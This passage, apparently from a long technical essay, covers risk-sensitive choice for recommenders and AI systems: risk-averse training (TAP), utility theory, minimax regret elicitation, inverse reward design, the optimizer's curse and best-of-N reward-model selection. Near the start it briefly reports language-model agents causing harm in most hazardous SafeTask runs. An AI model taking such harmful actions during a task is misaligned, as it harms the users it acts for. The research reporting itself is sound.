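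TAP also rescales its risk aversion to 2 per standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without this step, the aversion faded as the agent's attempts grew more alike, and harm rose to 91% for OLMo and almost 100% for Gemma. The drawback is that a task with small stakes gets as much caution as one with large stakes. The result can be more cautious than many long-term savers would want. In a test on American investment returns since 1927, TAP put nearly everything into Treasury bills, with an expected return of 3.3% a year, while GRPO chose shares, with an expected return of 12.2%.

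For SafeTask, Dong and colleagues kept only tasks in which acting at once has a better average reward and checking first has better worst cases, so GRPO's preference for acting at once follows from how they selected the tasks. The informative finding is that TAP taught the models to check without making them refuse, though they still caused harm in most hazardous SafeTask runs. The aversion of 2 was assumed rather than estimated from users.

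### Does a correct utility already include caution?

*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) states in an appendix the standard view that attitudes to risk over consequences are part of the utility function. Someone who is cautious about money has a concave utility for money, so the average of their utilities already reflects that caution, and a further penalty would count it twice. For a diner with a = 0.01, restaurant B has a certainty equivalent of 71.9 and restaurant A has one of 69.9, so B is better. If a designer subtracts the same penalty again, A scores 69.8 and B scores 68.8, and the diner gets the wrong restaurant.

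Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "utility", which Thoma distinguishes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. It can mean whatever numbers reproduce a person's choices between gambles, in which case it includes all their caution. It can also mean how far an outcome fulfils the person's goals, in which case maximising average utility rules out any caution beyond what diminishing value explains.

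Thoma thinks this is too strict, and gives the example of a rescue centre with one team and two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three. If each additional life is worth as much as the last, the second accident has the higher average value, at 1.5 lives to one. Thoma expects that many people would still choose the first, and finds that neither irrational nor immoral. The case for allowing this choice is stronger still if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the second accident's average is still slightly higher, at 1.02 lives.

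Buchak, in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, offers a theory that permits such choices by treating risk attitude as a third component alongside utilities and probabilities. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, we can compute an ordinary expected utility by starting from the worst outcome and adding each step up, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. Buchak puts that chance through a function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. For the version of B that is worth 50 or 100 with equal chances,

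value of B = 50 + r(0.5) × 50

This is the usual average of 75 when r(p) = p, and 62.5 when r(p) = p². A sure 70 is better whenever r(0.5) is below 0.4, even if the numbers are true measures of how good the dinners are. BROIL's mixture of average and CVaR is a rule of this kind, with an r that rises steeply once p passes 0.9.

The theory can also fit both majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. It does so if, for example, utility equals dollars and r(0.8) = 0.7, r(0.25) = 0.2 and r(0.2) = 0.16. A sure $3,000 then has a value of 3,000, more than the 2,800 for an 80% chance of $4,000, and a 20% chance of $4,000 has a value of 640, more than the 600 for a 25% chance of $3,000.

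Defenders of expected utility can also account for these choices by describing the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 is a different outcome from winning nothing when every option was risky, and a person may dislike the first more. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, adopts this reply but acknowledges that it makes any behaviour compatible with maximising expected utility. Von Neumann's way of measuring utility also no longer works, because no gamble can have "and I didn't gamble" as part of a prize. This is a serious problem for a recommender, which would lose its main way of finding out how much a bad result matters.

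Another argument for a penalty is that people may dislike unknown probabilities. A diner might accept a gamble with known odds but refuse one whose odds are a model's guess. Questions about gambles with stated odds don't measure this reluctance, so a penalty for it isn't double counting. The penalty should then apply only to epistemic uncertainty, which accounts for 400 of B's total variance of 625. If A's spread is all disagreement, the choice then switches to A at a = 1/40 instead of 1/60. A follower of Savage would reply that a designer who distrusts the probabilities should correct them. I think that's better when there is enough data to do it, but for a new restaurant there often isn't.

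In practice, whether to adjust values for risk depends on whether they came from choices between gambles, which already reflect a person's caution. Star ratings and reward model scores usually didn't, so they contain little or none of that caution, and adjusting them is legitimate. TAP's formula fits this rule, because it treats the reward as not yet adjusted for risk and applies a utility function to it. But if the penalty for a deleted database already reflected how much users dread the risk, TAP would count their caution twice.

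### Whose attitude to risk

A cautious diner and an adventurous one should get different recommendations from the same three distributions. Thoma argues that a system acting for individual users should reflect their attitudes to risk, or at least let them choose how much risk it takes. A designer or regulator who controls thousands of such choices, however, sees them as one large gamble. Thoma concludes that, from that position, each choice should be risk neutral, because the total will almost certainly be better.

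In the restaurant example, this depends heavily on the errors being independent. If they are, B beats A by an average of 5,000 points over 1,000 dinners, with a standard deviation of about 800, so B is almost certain to be better in total. But if 20 of B's 25 points of standard deviation come from uncertainty about the restaurant itself, which all the diners share, the chance that A would have been better in total is about 40%, however many people eat there.

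An adviser may also owe other people more caution than they would choose for themselves. Thoma notes that some moral philosophers defend a duty to be risk averse, for instance through precautionary principles. This duty would be the adviser's, so the client's utility function doesn't already include it. But a diner who would gladly have tried B loses 5 points on average when the assistant recommends the safer dish. That loss is hard to justify for a dinner, though caution is easier to justify for a treatment with irreversible side effects.

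If a language model makes the choice and nobody specifies an attitude to risk, the choice depends on the model's own tendencies. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures these by offering models gambles over dollars and tokens, first without real-world detail and then with it, to see whether their caution changes. For users who need predictable behaviour in new settings, it recommends models whose attitude to risk varies little between domains.

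Some systems try to learn each person's attitude to risk from their behaviour. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2020) did this for online shoppers in *Learning Personalized Risk Preferences for Recommendation*, using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. They use a product's past ratings to estimate the odds that a shopper will be satisfied. They then treat each possible rating as a gain or loss relative to what the shopper expects, scaled by the price. For a $50 product and a shopper who expects four stars, five stars is a gain of about $38 and one star is a loss of nearly $50. The model estimates how strongly each shopper feels gains and losses and how each shopper distorts the odds. They report better recommendations than many classical methods on several shopping datasets. However, purchases are indirect evidence of risk attitude, since a shopper who buys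 only well-reviewed products may have had no time to look further.

Ignoring risk attitudes can also distort what a system learns about preferences. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated people choosing between actions of a robot moving through a crowd, where each action could lead to several outcomes. One learner assumed that people maximise expected utility, and the other allowed for prospect theory. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, the first learner kept making serious mistakes however many comparisons it was given, probably because it fitted their caution by distorting the values of the outcomes. The second learner's regret fell steadily. When the simulated people maximised expected utility, the first, simpler learner did better. The study had no human participants, and the successful learner matched the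 model used to simulate people's choices, so real users would be a harder test.

A learner also scores better on the study's measure of success if it reproduces people's distortions of probability. Under one of the study's settings, a 1% chance counts as about 8%. A person who fears a collision more than its average harm suggests may have a good reason, but someone who treats 1% as 8% is probably making a mistake they would want an adviser to correct. A recommender could keep the learned values of gains and losses but use its own best estimates of the odds. It would then sometimes recommend a restaurant the diner would have been too nervous to pick, and it would need to tell them the odds so they could still refuse.

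## Choosing without probabilities: worst cases and greatest regret

Expected utility, exponential utility and CVaR all need a probability for every value an option could have. Sometimes the data don't provide one. A new user's first three answers rule out some utility functions but may not show which of the remaining ones is most likely. A designer can then make up probabilities or use a rule that works without them.

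Suppose the recommender uses only a range of values for each restaurant, from two standard deviations below the mean to two above, with no assumption about where in that range the true value lies. The ranges are 60 to 80 for A, 25 to 125 for B and 56 to 64 for C.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. The worst cases are 60 for A, 25 for B and 56 for C, so it picks A.

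Minimax regret picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. To find the greatest regret for an option A, we assume A has its lowest possible value and its rivals have their highest. For example, A could be worth 60 when B is worth 125, so choosing A could lead to a regret of 65.

| Recommended | Greatest loss against A | Greatest loss against B | Greatest loss against C | Greatest regret |
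|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65 | 4 | 65 |
| B | 55 | – | 39 | 55 |
| C | 24 | 69 | – | 69 |

Minimax regret picks B, which has the lowest worst case of the three. The rules differ because maximin considers only each option's lowest value, so it would still pick A even if B could be worth 1,000. Minimax regret also counts what the diner might miss, and a diner sent to A might miss a great deal at B.

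Minimax regret selects B over A because 80 − 25 is less than 125 − 60. Rearranging gives 80 + 60 < 125 + 25, so B's range has the higher midpoint. For these two restaurants, the rule therefore gives the same choice as the average.

### The regret method

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, built a recommendation method on this rule. It starts from a set U of feasible utility functions, which contains every function that fits what the user has said so far. For options x and y,

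R(x, y) = the largest value of u(y) − u(x) for any u in U

MR(x) = the largest R(x, y) for any available y

The system recommends the option with the smallest MR. In the table, R(A, C) is 4 and MR(A) is 65.

Checking every pair is easy with three restaurants, but one of the paper's test problems, renting a car, has 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars. The method makes this manageable partly by writing utility as a sum of small terms, each of which depends on a few attributes. The car problem has 36 terms with 435 unknown numbers in total, so the system needs limits on those instead of on 62 billion numbers.

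The program also avoids comparing every car with every other. It starts with a short list of rivals and finds the car with the least regret against that list. It then searches all the cars for the rival that gives this choice the most regret. If that rival raises the regret, the program adds it to the list and repeats the process.

With the restaurants, we might start with only C on the list. C looks best, with no regret, but its strongest rival is B, with a loss of 69. With B and C on the list, B looks best, with a regret of 39, but its strongest rival is A, with a loss of 55. With all three on the list, B is still best, with a regret of 55, and no rival raises that figure, so the search ends. For rental cars, the program needed only seven rivals and took 40 seconds. A house-buying problem with 48 million possible houses also needed seven and took two seconds.

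### How an answer shrinks the set

If the greatest regret is too high, the system asks the user a question. Boutilier and colleagues mostly ask whether a value is above some number q. The user can answer by choosing between the item and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes. A yes raises the value's lower limit to q, and a no lowers its upper limit to q.

Suppose the system asks whether B is worth more than 70. If the answer is yes, B is worth 70 to 125, and recommending it has a greatest regret of 80 − 70 = 10. If the answer is no, B is worth at most 70, so the system recommends A, with a greatest regret of 70 − 60 = 10. Either answer reduces the greatest regret from 55 to 10. Questions about C would leave it at 55, however precise the answers.

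One simple strategy is to always halve the widest range. This guarantees steady progress but wastes questions on products that don't exist. A better strategy is to ask only about the current recommendation and its strongest rival, choosing whichever of their terms has the widest range. Boutilier and colleagues tested both on simulated users, averaging over 45 trials. With the better strategy, the greatest regret for rental cars fell from 18% of the highest utility to under 2% after 80 questions, and to almost zero after 160. For houses, it fell from 40% to under 5% after about 120.

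In the car rental problem, exact calculation took 83 seconds per question, but stopping it after five seconds made the questions no less useful. The simulated users answered every question correctly, and few real customers would answer 80 questions about gambles to rent a car. According to the paper, 160 questions may be too many for ordinary purchases but are reasonable for high-stakes ones.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, make the questions easier to answer. People have trouble comparing options on more than five or six attributes at once, so most of their questions involve only a few attributes and hold the rest fixed. For example, someone might compare two combinations of engine and gearbox in an otherwise identical car. The system must still ask some questions about whole cars, two for each term of the utility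 function, to put all the terms on one scale. Braziunas and Boutilier say earlier regret-based work ignored this requirement.

Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, extend the method to decisions with uncertain results, such as choosing between treatments with known success rates. They replace each option's utility with its expected utility and leave the rest of the method unchanged. They also note that minimax regret, the smallest greatest regret among the options, cannot rise when the user gives more information, because this only removes utility functions from the set.

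Choosing the question with the best guaranteed improvement fails when no question guarantees one. For example, asking whether A is worth more than 70 does not guarantee an improvement, because a no would cut the greatest regret to 45 but a yes would leave it at 55. Wang and Boutilier found situations where every available question had this problem, so a system that required a guaranteed improvement would stop asking. They instead weight each answer by its probability when choosing a question, but still choose the recommendation without probabilities.

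### When to stop asking

Greatest regret limits how much further questions can improve a recommendation. If the current recommendation is at most 10 points worse than the best option, knowing the user's preferences perfectly would improve it by at most 10 points.

Suppose a traveller can fly direct for £300 or with one stop for £220, and the assistant doesn't know how much they would pay to avoid the stop.

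| Possible value of avoiding the stop | Greatest regret, direct flight | Greatest regret, one stop |
|---|---|---|
| £90 to £400 | £0 | £320 |
| £70 to £400 | £10 | £320 |
| £20 to £140 | £60 | £60 |

In the first row, the assistant is very unsure about the traveller's preference, but the direct flight is best at every possible value, so there is no point in asking. In the second, asking could save at most £10, which may not be worth the interruption. In the third, the range is the narrowest, but asking could save the most.

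### Kidneys and housing

Some decisions are important enough to justify carefully interviewing the people who make them. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) consider policies for allocating scarce kidneys and housing. In 2019, about 95,000 people were on the American kidney waiting list, and surgeons performed 23,401 transplants. In Los Angeles, over 66,000 people were homeless on any given night, and 22,769 housing units became available in a year. Officials there have to balance aims such as preventing returns to homelessness and treating racial groups fairly. They can usually choose between two policies but find it very hard to state all their preferences.

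The method describes each policy by perhaps 10 or 20 measures and values it by a weighted sum of them. The set U contains all the weights the officials might hold. The system asks around ten questions, each comparing two policies, and every answer rules out some weights. It chooses questions by how good the final recommendation would be if the answers were the least helpful possible and the officials' weights were the least favourable of those remaining. An earlier kidney study, *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2020), also chose questions this way, to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

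Vayanos and colleagues tested the maximin version on random data with 50 simulated people. They scaled utility so that 0 is the level guaranteed without asking any questions and 1 is the level guaranteed with full knowledge. The best earlier method in the comparison, by Sauré and Vielma, uses probabilities.

| After ten questions, each chosen in light of earlier answers | Vayanos and colleagues | Sauré and Vielma | Random questions |
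|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed utility, worst case | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Guaranteed utility, average | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| True rank of the recommended item, average (1 is best) | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

The new method's guarantees are far better than the probabilistic method's, as expected, because it is designed to maximise them. After five questions, the items it recommended were also better, with an average rank of 5.7 against 7.5, but by the tenth question they were no better on average.

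The choice between maximin and minimax regret also affects which questions are best. In a separate test by Vayanos and colleagues, questions chosen for maximin gave a guaranteed utility of 0.84 and a greatest regret of 0.58, while questions chosen for minimax regret gave 0.75 and 0.53.

Maximin can even make questions look useless. Vayanos and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the recommender can blend options in any proportion. Suppose an agency can divide its budget between shelters, worth 100w, and permanent flats, worth 100(1 − w), where w could be anything from 0 to 1. An even split is worth 50 whatever w is. If the system asks which use is better, w could still be 0.5 after either answer. Every split would then be worth 50, so asking doesn't improve the worst case. But asking does reduce the greatest regret from 50 to 0, because spending everything on the use the agency prefers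 is best at every remaining w.

### Inverse reward design

The set of plausible preferences can also come from a reward function that somebody wrote down. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is no lava and doesn't mention lava in the reward. If the robot later encounters lava and optimizes the reward as written, it may drive into it.

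Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by her true standards:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of that behaviour)

A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. The robot then works backwards from the written reward to find which true rewards are plausible. A different penalty for grass would have changed the behaviour in training, so the written reward is informative about grass. Changing the lava penalty would have had no effect on that behaviour, so rewards with different lava penalties all remain plausible.

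The robot then plans cautiously over the plausible rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists maximising the worst-case reward as one way to do this. Suppose a route through lava takes 3 steps and a detour takes 7, each step costs 1, and the plausible rewards for crossing the lava are +20, 0 and −20. In the worst case, the lava route is worth −23 and the detour −7, so the robot takes the detour. If the three rewards are equally likely, they average 0, so a robot planning with the average would cross the lava and save four steps. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) plans with the average reward, though it combines evidence from several training environments and mentions cautious planning as an alternative.

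In simulated grid worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the cautious robot avoided lava and did substantially better than one that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The same caution would make it avoid harmless surfaces that were missing from the training environment, such as fresh tarmac.

### How the designer draws the set

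Both rules depend entirely on which values the set includes, and the edge of the set is often a convention, such as two standard deviations. With ranges of four standard deviations, A's worst case is 50 and C's is 52, so maximin switches to C. With ranges of a fifth of a standard deviation, maximin picks B. Minimax regret picks B at all three widths because widening the ranges doesn't move their midpoints, though this rule would also switch to C beyond about 6.7 standard deviations.

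The scale of each utility function also matters, as it did for averages. The diner values A, B and C at 70, 100 and 60 if they like chilli and at 70, 50 and 60 if they don't. The greatest regrets are 30 for A, 20 for B and 40 for C, so minimax regret picks B. Doubling the differences in the second case raises B's greatest regret to 40, and the choice moves to A. Maximin is even more sensitive, because its choice can change when a constant is added to every value in one case, which leaves regrets unchanged. Adding 40 to every value in the second case doesn't change the diner's preferences, but it raises B's worst case from 50 to 90 while A's stays at 70, so maximin switches from A to B. Cautious planning in inverse reward design also depends on where each reward function's zero is set. One remedy is to measure every plausible reward relative to a common reference point, such as a familiar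 patch of ground.

A wrong answer can remove the user's true preferences from the set. Suppose A is worth 70 and B is worth 110, but the diner misclicks and says B is worth less than 70. The system recommends A and calculates a greatest regret of 10, but the actual regret is 40.

Vayanos and colleagues guard against this by allowing for small errors. If someone says they prefer x to y, the method keeps any weights under which y is better by no more than a small margin, and it limits the sum of these margins across all the answers. This allows for wrong answers caused by hesitation between nearly equal options, but not for a misclick between very different ones.

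Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, instead count how many of the user's answers would be mistakes if a candidate set of weights were the true one. They keep the candidates with the fewest mistakes or nearly the fewest. If a user errs 10% of the time, and a false candidate disagrees with the true weights on ten questions, the false candidate will have eight more mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. It will usually be eliminated, while a single misclick will rarely eliminate the true weights. The method needs no probabilities over the candidates, but the designer has to decide how many extra mistakes to tolerate.

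### Options that nobody would choose

Minimax regret can reverse its choice between two options when a third appears, even if the third is itself a poor choice. Suppose restaurant D opens, with a value between 40 and 100. Its greatest regret is 85, so the rule wouldn't recommend it. But B could be worth 25 when D is worth 100, which raises B's greatest regret from 55 to 75. A's greatest regret stays at 65, because it still comes from the comparison with B. The recommendation therefore moves from B to A, even though neither restaurant has changed. Maximin doesn't have this problem, since it scores each option separately.

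Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and they also acknowledge that Leonard Savage, who introduced the rule, could not give a categorical defence of it. The reversal does little harm, though, once the diner's answers to questions have made the greatest regret small. If A's greatest regret is 2 points after D opens, the diner loses at most 2 points by going to A, whatever caused the switch. With greatest regrets of 65 and 75, the reversal is a serious fault, and before applying the rule a designer should at least remove options that could never be best. That wouldn't remove D, which could be the best of the four.

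### Whether the rules are too cautious

Boutilier and colleagues answer critics who say that planning for the worst case is too pessimistic and that a decision maker might as well estimate probabilities. They argue that sensible probabilities over the utility functions of many different users are hard to choose and slow to compute with, while limits on values are easier to obtain. Greatest regret is also an upper bound on average regret under any probabilities within the set. They add that a good average is little comfort to someone for whom the recommendation turns out badly. Some procurement clients wanted a guarantee about how much money they could be losing, even if the chance of losing it was small.

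The bound can be very loose. B's greatest regret is 55, but its average regret under the original bell curves was only 7.9. Minimax regret isn't always too cautious, though. If nearly every reviewer valued B at around 40 and a few valued it at 125, the rule would still recommend B because the range would be unchanged. Both the worst-case rule and minimax regret use no information about which values within the range are more likely. CVaR is a compromise for a designer who has rough probabilities and still wants protection in bad cases.

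The best reply to the charge of pessimism is that the system can ask questions until the worst case is no longer very bad. In the restaurant example, one good question cut the greatest regret from 55 to 10. This reply doesn't apply to a system that cannot ask questions, for which even rough probabilities are probably better than none.

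## Why the top-scoring option tends to disappoint

Suppose a city has ten restaurants, each worth 70 points, and a preference model predicts their values with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The recommender picks the restaurant with the highest prediction, which is about 85 on average, but the diner gets a meal worth 70. With 100 such restaurants, the highest prediction averages about 95, while the meal is still worth 70.

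Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that it doesn't depend on normal errors or equal true values. The chosen option's prediction is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Therefore

prediction − true value, for the chosen option ≥ prediction − true value, for the truly best option

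The right-hand side averages zero if the predictions are unbiased, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

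The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. If three restaurants are each worth 70, the highest prediction is too high by 8.5 points on average. If they are worth 60, 70 and 80, the average excess falls to 5.4 points, and the recommender picks the best one 73% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which fixed a simulation error. The original paper reported 2.2 points instead of 5.4.

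Errors cause less disappointment when they affect all the options alike. Suppose two restaurants are both worth 70, and each prediction is equally likely to be 60 or 80. If the errors are independent, the higher prediction is 80 three times out of four and averages 75. If the errors always match, it averages 70, so there is no disappointment on average.

Gelman (2026), in a post also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but does not necessarily make the decision a bad one. When all the restaurants are worth 70, choosing the one with the highest prediction does no harm unless someone relies on that prediction of 95, for example to decide that the dinner justifies a two-hour drive.

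### Shrinking the predictions

The Bayesian correction combines each prediction with what was known beforehand. Suppose the true values of restaurants follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and each prediction V is the true value plus an error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value v, given V, is proportional to

exp(−(v − m)² / (2τ²) − (V − v)² / (2σ²))

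This is a normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where (v − m)/τ² = (V − v)/σ². Solving for v gives

corrected value = m + w(V − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The noisier the prediction, the smaller w is and the closer the corrected value is to m. If every restaurant is worth 70, τ and w are both zero, and every corrected value is 70. If true values vary with a standard deviation of 10, the same as the errors, w is 0.5. The highest of 100 predictions then averages about 105, while that restaurant's corrected value and true value both average about 88.

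Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when every prediction has the same noise and the same m, because a higher V then always gives a higher corrected value. Unequal noise can change the ranking. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. One box has an exact estimate of 50. The other nine have estimates that could be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest is 60. Each of the nine holds 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the exact box holds.

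The same can happen with restaurants. Suppose the means of 70 for A and 75 for B are raw averages of reviews, with an error of 5 for A and 20 for B. Suppose also that all restaurants average 65, with a standard deviation of 10. A's w is 100/125 = 0.8, so its corrected value is 69. B's w is 100/500 = 0.2, so its corrected value is 67, and A is now the better recommendation. *Decision System Engineering* describes this effect in admissions, where a cutoff on raw scores admits too many people from the group with noisier scores.

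Correct posterior means already include this shrinkage, so they need no further penalty for uncertainty. Each is the average true value given everything the recommender knows. The recommender chooses using only that information, so its choice of an option is not further evidence that the option is overrated. If the means in the original restaurant table are correct posterior means, B is worth 75 on average even after it is selected.

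The probabilities needed for a Bayesian correction are hard to get right. Ben-Haim asks where they are supposed to come from, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. The best correction also depends on the objective, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats estimating the winner's value and minimising regret as objectives that need different corrections.

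### A lower confidence bound

Suppose the average of 65 comes from established restaurants, but newly opened ones like B average only 50. B's corrected value should then be 50 + 0.2 × 25 = 55 instead of 67, while A's value is still right. A model that is most wrong about unfamiliar options will overrate some of them, and a recommender that picks the option with the highest value will tend to pick the overrated ones.

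A lower confidence bound is a simple protection against this. It scores each option by

mean − k × standard deviation

| k | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 68.75 | 68.75 | 59.5 |
| 1 | 65 | 50 | 58 |
| 3.33 | 53.3 | −8.3 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 50 | −25 | 52 |

The choice changes from B to A at k = 0.25 and from A to C at about k = 3.3. For a normal distribution, k = 0.25 means scoring each restaurant by its 40th percentile instead of its median, so even slight distrust of the model rules out B.

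The formula looks like a penalty for risk, but even someone who doesn't mind risk may want a lower bound, because the predicted average may be too high. The size of k can therefore be based on the model's past errors. Suppose recommended restaurants with a standard deviation of 5 have fallen short of their predictions by 2 points on average, and those with a standard deviation of 25 by 10 points. Setting k to 0.4 corrects both average shortfalls, and A then scores 68 to B's 65.

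The penalty should cover only epistemic uncertainty, which is 20 points for B. If A's standard deviation stays at 5, the recommendation then switches from B to A at k = 1/3.

### Why best-of-N can get worse

Best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, is the same kind of selection. The chosen response can still improve as N grows. When true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 10, the true value of the top-scoring option averages 81 for N = 10 and 88 for N = 100, although its score rises faster.

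In practice, the quality of the top-scoring response often rises and then falls as more responses are sampled. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains this by comparing the highest scores of correct and incorrect responses. Suppose half the responses are correct. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of incorrect responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Taking the better-scoring of two responses raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 59%. But with 1,000 responses, the best incorrect one scores about 6 and the best correct one about 4. The share of responses that are correct falls from 69% at a score of 1 to 1.5% at a score of 5.

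Recalibrating the scores wouldn't help, because best-of-N depends only on their order, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes. A useful correction needs information besides the score, such as an uncertainty estimate that differs between responses.

### Caution as a penalty for unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gets that information from a second network, the predictor. A reward model processes a response in layers, and its tenth layer outputs a long list of numbers that describe the response. The predictor learns to reproduce this list for up to 5,000 responses that the language model wrote to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and nobody has to label the responses as right or wrong.

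The predictor becomes accurate on responses like those and less accurate on unusual ones, so its error measures unfamiliarity. The method then picks the response with the highest

reward − λ × squared prediction error

Some learning systems use the same error as a bonus, called curiosity, to encourage exploration. Yu and colleagues call their version caution because it turns the bonus into a penalty. They put the reward and the error on a common scale, and in their experiments λ sets their relative weight, from 0 for the reward alone to 1 for the penalty alone.

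They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and up to 512 responses per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has varied reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy at N = 512, with the highest accuracy at any N in brackets.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
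|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 80.3% (81.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 22.1% (22.9%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model's score. Used alone, the penalty picks the response that looks most like the training responses. Its success there is strong evidence that the reward model was misleading on those tasks, but weaker evidence that the penalty measures the reward model's error correctly.

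Formatting explains part of the improvement. The instructions asked for the final answer on a marked line, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty filters out responses that don't follow this format. In one example, a long, wrong answer that lacked the marked line ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model alone, but 996th with the penalty. A simple rule rejecting answers without the marked line might achieve some of the same gain, so it would be a useful comparison.

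What the predictor imitates also matters. When it imitated a network with random weights instead of the reward model, final accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%. Making the predictor more accurate didn't help either. The versions closest in design to the reward model had about half the prediction error of the simpler ones, but their final accuracy was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues think the more accurate versions also reproduced the features of unusual responses too well, which left less error to signal that a response was unfamiliar.

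The paper also proves a result for a simplified case in which true quality depends on some features of a response and the reward model wrongly gives credit for others. If the wrong credit varies as much as true quality and is independent of it, plain best-of-N achieves only about 71% of the possible gain, however large N is. With a suitable penalty on the irrelevant features, the share approaches 100% as N grows. That improvement requires the predictor's error to identify exactly the features that mislead the reward model, which is a strong assumption for real text.

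### Bounds that allow for unreliable raters

A lower bound can also come from the statistics of the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) allows for raters who differ in reliability. Its model multiplies the reward gap between two responses by a number that depends on the rater's characteristics, such as age and familiarity with language models. If the number is near zero, the rater chooses nearly at random. If it is negative, the rater tends to choose the worse response.

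The method estimates the rewards and the reliabilities together, and its bounds include the extra uncertainty about the rewards that comes from not knowing the reliabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall from the best available response is at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as much data halves the limit. The constant depends on how well the data cover the best responses. Poor coverage of bad responses doesn't loosen the guarantee, because the penalty discourages choosing them.

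The model was trained on about 33,800 comparisons from an international dataset with 1,500 raters, and about 8,500 more were used to choose the training settings. It was then applied to 128 responses to each of 805 prompts. A separate, larger reward model served as the judge of quality.

| N | Plain best-of-N | With the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
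| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound helped at every N here, and in 17 of 20 comparisons when Liu and colleagues also applied it to three variants of best-of-N. But the gains were small compared with the effect of N. Both columns peak at N = 40, and plain best-of-N at 40 scores far higher than the lower-bound version at 128. A likely reason is that the bounds account for uncertainty about the model's weights but not about whether its form is correct. If the fixed features leave out something that matters, more data will narrow the bounds around the wrong value.

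### Staying close to the base model

Instead of penalising single responses, a designer can limit how strongly the selection favours rare ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most of the order of

C/N + √(N × ε²)

Here C is larger when good responses are rarer in the language model's normal output, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on that output. The formula leaves out constants and a slowly growing factor. More responses reduce the first term, because a good one is more likely to be among them, but increase the second.

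The second term grows because a reward model with a low average error can still make large errors on rare responses. If the mean squared error is 1, the model could be exactly right about 99% of responses and wrong by 10 points about the other 1%. The chance of including at least one of those rises from 1% with a single response to 63% with a set of 100. If the model overrates that response, best-of-N will probably pick it.

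Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, chooses at random, with weights that depend on the scores:

weight = max(0, (score − threshold) / β)

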